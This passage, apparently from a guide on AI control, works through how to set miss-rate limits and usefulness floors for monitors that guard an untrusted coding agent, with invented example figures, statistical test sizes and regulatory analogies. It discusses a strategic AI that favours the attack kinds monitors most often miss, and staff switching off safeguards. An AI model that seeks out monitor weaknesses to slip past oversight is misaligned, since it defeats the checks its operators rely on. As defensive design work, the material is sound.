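whatever the shares are. Suppose the team tries four kinds of attempt and the safeguards miss 2%, 5%, 8% and 30% of them. An AI that used these four kinds in any proportion would get past the safeguards at most 30% of the time. The average of 11% offers no such guarantee, because the AI might favour the fourth kind. Tests that seek out failures give a distorted picture of ordinary reliability, but here the distortion is useful, since a strategic AI may seek out the same failures. If the team tests all the safeguards together, the result also includes any weaknesses they share.

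The guarantee covers only the kinds of attempt the team tried. A more capable AI, or one with more time, might find a fifth kind that the safeguards miss 80% of the time. The security clause in IEC 61511 has the same limit, because it requires resilience against risks that somebody has identified. Fixing the worst weakness doesn't remove the doubt either. The developer might cut the 30% to 3% and report a worst case of 8%, but the team would have to search again to learn whether the fix had created a new weakness.

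The 30% worst-case miss rate also can't be multiplied by a demand rate to give a frequency of harm, as a PFD can, because nobody knows how often a given AI will attempt harm. At most, it gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance matters a great deal if the operator withdraws the AI as soon as the safeguards catch it. But if the operator dismisses each catch as another false block and lets the AI continue, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 97%.

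For these reasons, labelling a worst-case miss rate of 5% as SIL 1 would be misleading, even though 5% falls within the SIL 1 band. Khlaaf warns that borrowing safety terms without the rigour behind them can falsely reassure people.

The worst case may also be too pessimistic. Test teams may know more about the safeguards than the AI does, and guarding against everything they find could block a lot of harmless work. In the earlier example, a single monitor that falsely blocked 1% of actions reduced usefulness to 61%. An operator that required at least 77% usefulness could not accept that setting, even if it was the only one that met the worst-case limit. The operator would then need better monitors or a different job for the AI.

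The two limits conflict in this way only if the operator measures both on the same version of the system, with the same thresholds. Otherwise a developer could pass the adversarial test with strict settings and the usefulness test with loose ones, and no single system would have met both limits.

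## Writing and verifying the requirement: a worked example

Suppose a software company wants to use a coding agent that it can't fully trust. The agent completes 80% of the company's tasks, and a weaker trusted model, the fallback, completes 50%. Monitors check the agent's work, and when they block something, the fallback takes over the whole task. Each false block therefore hands one harmless task to the fallback, and usefulness is 0.80 − 0.30*f*, where *f* is the share of harmless tasks falsely blocked.

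The company and every number about its agent, staff, costs and tests are invented. A real operator would have to replace these numbers with its own.

### Fixing the safety limit first

The company first decides that no kind of harmful attempt may get past the safeguards more than 10% of the time in adversarial tests. The limit applies to each kind of attempt rather than to the average, because a strategic AI might use only the kind that succeeds most often.

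A limit of 10% would be far too loose if a single successful attempt could be catastrophic. It might suit an agent that can at worst damage backed-up code, if the company will withdraw the agent the first time it catches an attempt.

The company might not be the one to choose this number. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI must present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Whoever sets the limit should base it on the harm that a miss could do, and the company should write it down before anybody knows which monitor settings will pass.

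### Two candidate floors

One way to set a minimum usefulness is to find the completion rate above which the agent is worth its cost. Suppose a completed task is worth $20, and running the agent and its monitors costs $1.20 more per task than running the fallback alone. Over 100 tasks, the extra cost is $120, which is the value of 6 completed tasks. Since the fallback alone completes 50% of tasks, the system must complete more than 56% to be worth the extra cost.

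This is a very weak requirement. The safeguards could needlessly hand over almost 80% of the agent's work, and the company would still benefit slightly.

The other candidate comes from how staff react. Suppose a trial in the company finds that programmers start switching the safeguards off when false blocks affect more than one task in ten. The floor is then

$$0.80 - 0.30\times 0.10 = 0.77$$

The 77% floor is the one that applies, because any system that meets it also exceeds 56%. But that figure depends on how these particular programmers behave, and the evidence that false alarms cause bypassing is uneven, so a company should run such a trial before relying on a figure like one in ten. It should also record where the 77% came from, because if it later makes the safeguards impossible to switch off, the 77% will no longer be justified and the floor will drop to 56%.

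The requirement should state the one-in-ten limit as well as the 77%, because programmers react to interruptions, not to an average success rate. If the fallback improved, the system could stay above 77% even with many more false blocks.

### Comparing three settings

The company tests three settings of its monitors. The miss rates below are the highest rates compatible with the test results at 95% confidence, for the worst kind of attempt.

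| Setting | False blocks | Misses | Usefulness | Misses at most 10%? | Usefulness at least 77%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 79.4% | No | Yes |
| B | 8% | 10% | 77.6% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 25% | 3% | 72.5% | Yes | No |

Only B passes both tests. Compared with B, setting A gains 1.8 points of usefulness and triples the misses.

It may seem odd to reject C, which is the safest of the three and easily beats the fallback. The reason is that C would interrupt programmers more than twice as often as they tolerate. If they responded by doing a tenth of their work with the safeguards off, the share of harmful attempts that succeed would be

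$$0.9\times 3\% + 0.1\times 100\% = 12.7\%$$

which is worse than B. C loses its advantage once programmers do more than about 7% of their work unchecked. Even that assumes the agent attempts harm equally often with and without the safeguards.

If the company could reliably prevent bypassing, C would only have to exceed 56%. B and C would then both qualify, and the company could reasonably choose C, accepting the loss of 5.1 points for fewer misses. A floor excludes settings that are too poor to use, but it doesn't oblige an operator to choose the most useful setting that remains.

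The order of the two limits also matters. If the company had first required 79% usefulness, only A would have qualified. Any miss limit stricter than 30% would then have ruled out A too, so somebody would probably have argued that 30% was acceptable.

### Capping one error or minimising total cost

Statisticians have a name for this order. Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced in 1933, the decision-maker caps the more serious error and then makes the other as small as possible. If *M* is the miss rate, *F* the false-block rate and α the cap, the rule is

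$$\text{minimise } F \quad \text{subject to} \quad M \le \alpha$$

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, apply the Neyman-Pearson approach to classifiers, with cancer diagnosis as one example. Telling a sick patient that they are healthy can be fatal, while telling a healthy patient that they are sick causes expense and worry, so a hospital would cap the rate of the first error.

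A cap on misses suits AI control, and *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) gives a rule of this form. The usual textbook rule, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out, caps false alarms and maximises detection within that cap. An AI operator could easily copy the textbook rule by mistake, and would then limit false blocks and accept however many misses resulted.

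The Neyman-Pearson rule sets no minimum usefulness. With a cap of 10%, it selects B. With a cap of 5%, it selects C, and it would still select C if C's usefulness were 40%. With a minimum, it is possible that no setting is acceptable.

The main alternative is to minimise total expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to assign a cost to each kind of error and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. For the coding agent, the expected cost per task is

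$$(1-\pi)\,F\,C_F + \pi\,M\,C_M$$

where π is the share of tasks in which the agent attempts harm, *C<sub>F</sub>* is the cost of a false block and *C<sub>M</sub>* the cost of a miss. A false block loses 0.3 of a completed task on average, which is worth $6. Suppose a miss costs $1 million.

The setting with the lowest expected loss then depends on π. It is A if the agent attempts harm in fewer than one task in 556,000, C if it does so in more than one in 69,000, and B in between. At 1,000 tasks a day, the company should choose A if it expects fewer than one attempt every 18 months, and C if it expects more than one every ten weeks. Nobody can estimate π that closely for an AI that has never been caught attempting harm. The Neyman-Pearson rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use π.

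Elkan's principle also gives a threshold for a single task. In the notation of *Imbalanced classification* (2020), the threshold is *C*<sub>0</sub>/(*C*<sub>0</sub> + *C*<sub>1</sub>), which here means blocking a task if its probability of being harmful exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M} = \frac{6}{1{,}000{,}006}$$

or about 6 in a million. To apply this, the monitor's scores would have to be accurate probabilities down to a few in a million, and it would be very hard to check that they were.

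The cost rule still avoids a cap's sharp cutoff, which treats 9.9% misses as acceptable and 10.1% as unacceptable, even if removing the last fraction of a point means losing a lot of useful work. It is the better choice for errors that are common, repairable and borne by the operator, such as an honest agent deleting test files. A cap suits harm that is rare, hard to reverse or likely to fall on other people. *Imbalanced classification* adds that the cost rule gives no explicit control over either error, so the setting it selects may have a miss rate that nobody would have approved.

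The company can use both, as plant owners do when they compare the costs of designs that already meet the required SIL. It first rules out settings that fail the safety limit or the floor, then chooses among the rest by cost.

### When no setting passes

Suppose the company discovers that the agent could reach customers' data, and tightens the miss limit to 5%. A and B now miss too much, and C is still below the floor.

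An obvious first step is to try a setting between B and C. If the scores of harmless and harmful tasks follow the kind of bell curves assumed earlier, B's monitor could reduce misses to 5% by falsely blocking about 15% of harmless tasks. Usefulness would be 75.5%, so this setting would fail too.

On the same assumptions, a monitor with 5% misses and 10% false blocks would need about 2.9 standard deviations between the two bell curves, up from 2.7, which is a fairly modest improvement. A system at the floor completes 77% of tasks, or the equivalent of 71% after its extra cost, compared with 50% for the fallback. At 1,000 tasks a day, that 21-point difference is worth $4,200 a day, so the company could spend up to that much on better monitoring before the agent stopped being worthwhile.

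Suppose a fifth of the tasks involve live systems, and these tasks account for 18 of the 25 false blocks C causes in every 100 tasks. If the company gives all the live-system tasks to the fallback from the start, C falsely blocks only 7 of the other 80. Its usefulness on those 80 is 77.4%, so it passes, provided new tests confirm its miss rate on this narrower set of tasks.

The exclusions are consistent with the purpose of the 77% floor, which was to keep programmers from switching off the safeguards, because a task that starts with the fallback interrupts nobody. They could still look like cheating, because the company now completes 71.9 of the 100 tasks, slightly fewer than the 72.5 it would have completed with C and no exclusions. The number falls because 27 tasks go to the fallback instead of 25. The company should still compare the 71.9% with the 56% floor, which concerns cost. Otherwise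 it could exclude nearly everything, meet the 77% floor on the few tasks left, and pay for an agent that hardly did any work.

With the fallback alone, the company completes 50% of its tasks and saves the cost of the agent and its monitors. This is the sensible arrangement while the company works on a better monitor or a narrower job.

**No deployment.** Even the fallback may not be worth running if checking its failures takes more of the programmers' time than its successes save.

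Loosening the limit back to 10% is not on this list, although it would be the easiest way to get a passing result. The company chose 5% because of what the agent could do to customers' data. The failure of all three settings is evidence about the monitors, and it doesn't make a data leak any less harmful. Relaxing the limit would also expose customers to more risk while the company kept the extra output.

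A safety limit can still change for a good reason. If the company removed the agent's access to customers' data, the possible harm would be smaller and 10% might be right again. That decision should be based on evidence about the harm and made by people who aren't responsible for output.

### Testing both limits

A test in which no harmful attempt succeeds doesn't prove that none ever will. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

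$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A company therefore needs about 300 trials without an event to show that a rate is below 1%. Tong and colleagues give the exact formula, *n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The middle column of the next table uses this formula with δ at 5%. The last column gives the largest number of misses in a test of 200 attempts that would still show the limit is met.

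| Miss limit | Attempts needed if none succeeds | Misses allowed in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12 |
| 5% | 59 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | Too few attempts |

A measured miss rate has to be well below the limit to count as a pass. With 200 attempts, the company can accept 12 misses, or 6%, as evidence that the true rate is no more than 10%. If the company instead adjusted the monitor to miss exactly 10% of the test attempts, the true rate would be about as likely to exceed the limit as to meet it. Tong and colleagues simulated this practice 1,000 times with a limit of 5%, and only about half of the resulting classifiers met the limit.

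Testing many settings also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose the company tries 20 settings that are all slightly over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The company can guard against this by choosing a setting with one set of attempts and confirming it with another.

The bound assumes that trials are independent, but adversarial attempts often aren't. The company may learn little more from 300 slight variations on one idea than from a single attempt. It also needs enough attempts of each kind. At two hours per attempt, making 200 attempts of each of four kinds would take 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks for one person.

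False blocks are much easier to test because the company's ordinary work supplies the trials. Finding no more than 52 false blocks in 650 harmless tasks would be enough to show that B's false-block rate is below 10%. The agent handles that many tasks in less than a working day.

Testing the 77% floor directly takes longer because B's usefulness is only 0.6 percentage points above it and task success depends on much besides the safeguards. The company would need results from about 13,000 tasks, or two weeks of work, to be 95% confident that B is above the floor. This is another reason to write the false-block limit into the requirement.

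### The requirement in full

The company can now write everything down. Setting B meets this version, which uses the original limit of 10%.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | The coding agent, fallback and monitors, in the versions and settings listed with the test results, working on the company's ordinary programming tasks |
| Safety limit | Each kind of harmful attempt gets past the safeguards at most 10% of the time in adversarial tests, at 95% confidence |
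| Usefulness floor | The system completes at least 77% of harmless tasks, and false blocks affect at most 10% of them |
| Reasons | The company can restore any code the agent damages. Programmers switch off safeguards when false blocks exceed one task in ten. The agent costs more than it is worth at 56% or below |
| Conflict | If no setting meets both limits, the company improves the monitors, narrows the job or stops using the agent. It does not relax the safety limit |
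| Measurement | Testers and reviewers measure both limits on the same settings, with at least 200 attempts of each kind and 650 harmless tasks a month |
| Review | March 31, 2027, or earlier if a model, a monitor or the agent's access changes |
| Owners | The head of engineering, by name, answers for the floor. The head of security, by name, answers for the safety limit. Neither may change the other's number |

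The company also needs to decide in advance what happens if usefulness falls. It can use bands like those for reactor scrams, in which a small departure leads to an investigation and a large one to stronger measures.

| Usefulness over a month | Response |
|---|---|
| 77% or more | The owner reports the figure |
| 74% to 77% | The owner finds the cause within two weeks, and nobody changes a threshold until then |
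| Above 56% but below 74% | The company narrows the agent's job while it repairs or replaces the monitors |
| 56% or less | The fallback takes over all the work |

If false blocks exceed 10%, the owner investigates even if usefulness is still above 77%. The safety limit has no intermediate stage, so if the system fails an adversarial test, the fallback takes over the same day.

The rate can be misleading in a month with little work, as it can for a reactor that has run only briefly. For such a month, the company could report the number of tasks and false blocks without calculating a rate, just as NRC guidance has reactor owners report the underlying data. Reactor owners submit their own figures every quarter, and NRC inspectors regularly verify them. Someone outside the company's engineering department could likewise recheck a sample of blocked tasks, since engineers who want a looser monitor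 have a reason to classify blocks as false.

### Who should set the floor

The example lets the company set the minimum usefulness. The argument for this is that the company pays for lost work and knows what the work is worth. Some support for this comes from carmakers' experience with false alarms. Automatic emergency braking stops a car when a collision is imminent, but a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. In its 2024 rule on these systems, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, observed that with earlier technologies, manufacturers had a strong incentive to reduce false positives and succeeded even without specific requirements.

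A deployer that sets the usefulness floor may also be setting the safety limit. It could then choose both numbers to fit a system it already has, and present a loose monitor as the only way to reach the floor. This is much less of a problem if somebody else sets the safety limit, as Wasil and colleagues propose, because the deployer can't then use a high floor to justify more misses.

A second possibility is a standard like IEC 61511 that requires each deployer to state a figure and, in a stronger version, to justify it. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for this kind of regulation in general, because AI systems are too varied and change too fast for uniform limits. They say regulators should require firms to identify their own risks, plan how to manage them and document what they do, subject to audits and continual updates. They cite evidence that similar planning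 requirements reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness, but acknowledge that good results are never guaranteed.

A firm can, however, document its reasoning perfectly and still run a poor system. NHTSA considered accepting, in place of a false-braking test, records showing that manufacturers had followed good engineering processes. It decided against this because it wanted to test finished cars, although it thought that following such processes in good faith would probably make cars safer. For AI, the documents would have to include measured results that an auditor could reproduce. Otherwise, the stated figure might get no more attention than many engineers give to the spurious trip rate.

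NHTSA chose a third option, a fixed minimum, which it checks with two tests. In the first, a car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate, the kind used to cover roadworks. In the second, it passes between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more (a quarter of gravitational acceleration) to what the driver applies in either test. The advocacy group Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

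The rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to most new cars from September 2029. It also requires the system to avoid collisions in other tests and, with a few exceptions, bars manufacturers from providing a control that lowers the system's performance below the required level. A manufacturer therefore can't pass the false-braking tests by making the system less responsive to real dangers, or rely on drivers to switch it off if it annoys them.

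Industry groups objected that a car could be programmed to pass specific tests, and that two scenarios can't represent real driving. NHTSA agreed that the tests were far from comprehensive but kept them as a minimum. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed tests for a narrow function such as AI-assisted braking, but expect them to be much harder to apply to general-purpose models. A coding agent's tasks vary far more than a car's encounters with steel plates, so a universal floor of 77% would mean very different things at different companies.

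A mandatory minimum could also lead developers to weaken their safeguards. Suppose the legal minimum is 77% and a developer's only safe setting, C, falls below it. The developer could build a better monitor, withdraw its product, or move to a looser setting and argue that this was safe enough. The last option is the quickest and cheapest. Some nuclear industry representatives raised a similar worry with the NRC about counting manual scrams.

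A government can also apply this pressure as a customer. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause for AI suppliers. The draft said that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The agency removed this demand from its revised proposal in June, after industry criticism (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). A model's refusal to answer is different from a monitor's false block, but a rule against either could require a supplier to remove a safeguard.

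NHTSA can impose a minimum without much of this risk because it tests the same car for missed collisions, and a car doesn't try to find situations that the test left out. No test of an AI's deliberate misses is as dependable. Until one is, the safest arrangement is probably a standard that requires a stated and justified minimum, and a safety limit that the deployer can't change. A fixed minimum makes more sense for narrow uses where the main danger is an unintentional mistake.

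### Common errors

Most mistakes in writing or checking such a requirement leave signs that a reviewer can look for.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Choosing the floor after measuring the system | The floor is just below the measured usefulness, and its date is later than the test's |
| Relaxing the safety limit to get a pass | The limit changes soon after a failed test, with no new evidence about the possible harm |
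| Testing safety on strict settings and usefulness on loose ones | The two test reports list different versions or thresholds |
| Comparing a rate per action with a limit per task | The reported rate is tiny, but users complain. At 0.08% per action, false blocks affect about 8% of 100-action tasks |
| Treating no misses in a small test as proof of safety | The report gives a percentage without the number of attempts. No misses in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of 14% |
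| Retesting until something passes | The report describes one successful test, but the records contain many failed ones and no confirmation on new attempts |
| Setting only an average | The company meets its floor while one team's usefulness is far below it |
| Counting unchecked work as a success | Usefulness rises at the same time as the share of work done with the safeguards off |
| Keeping an old floor after a model changes | Usefulness still passes, but the safeguards hand over a much larger share of tasks than before |
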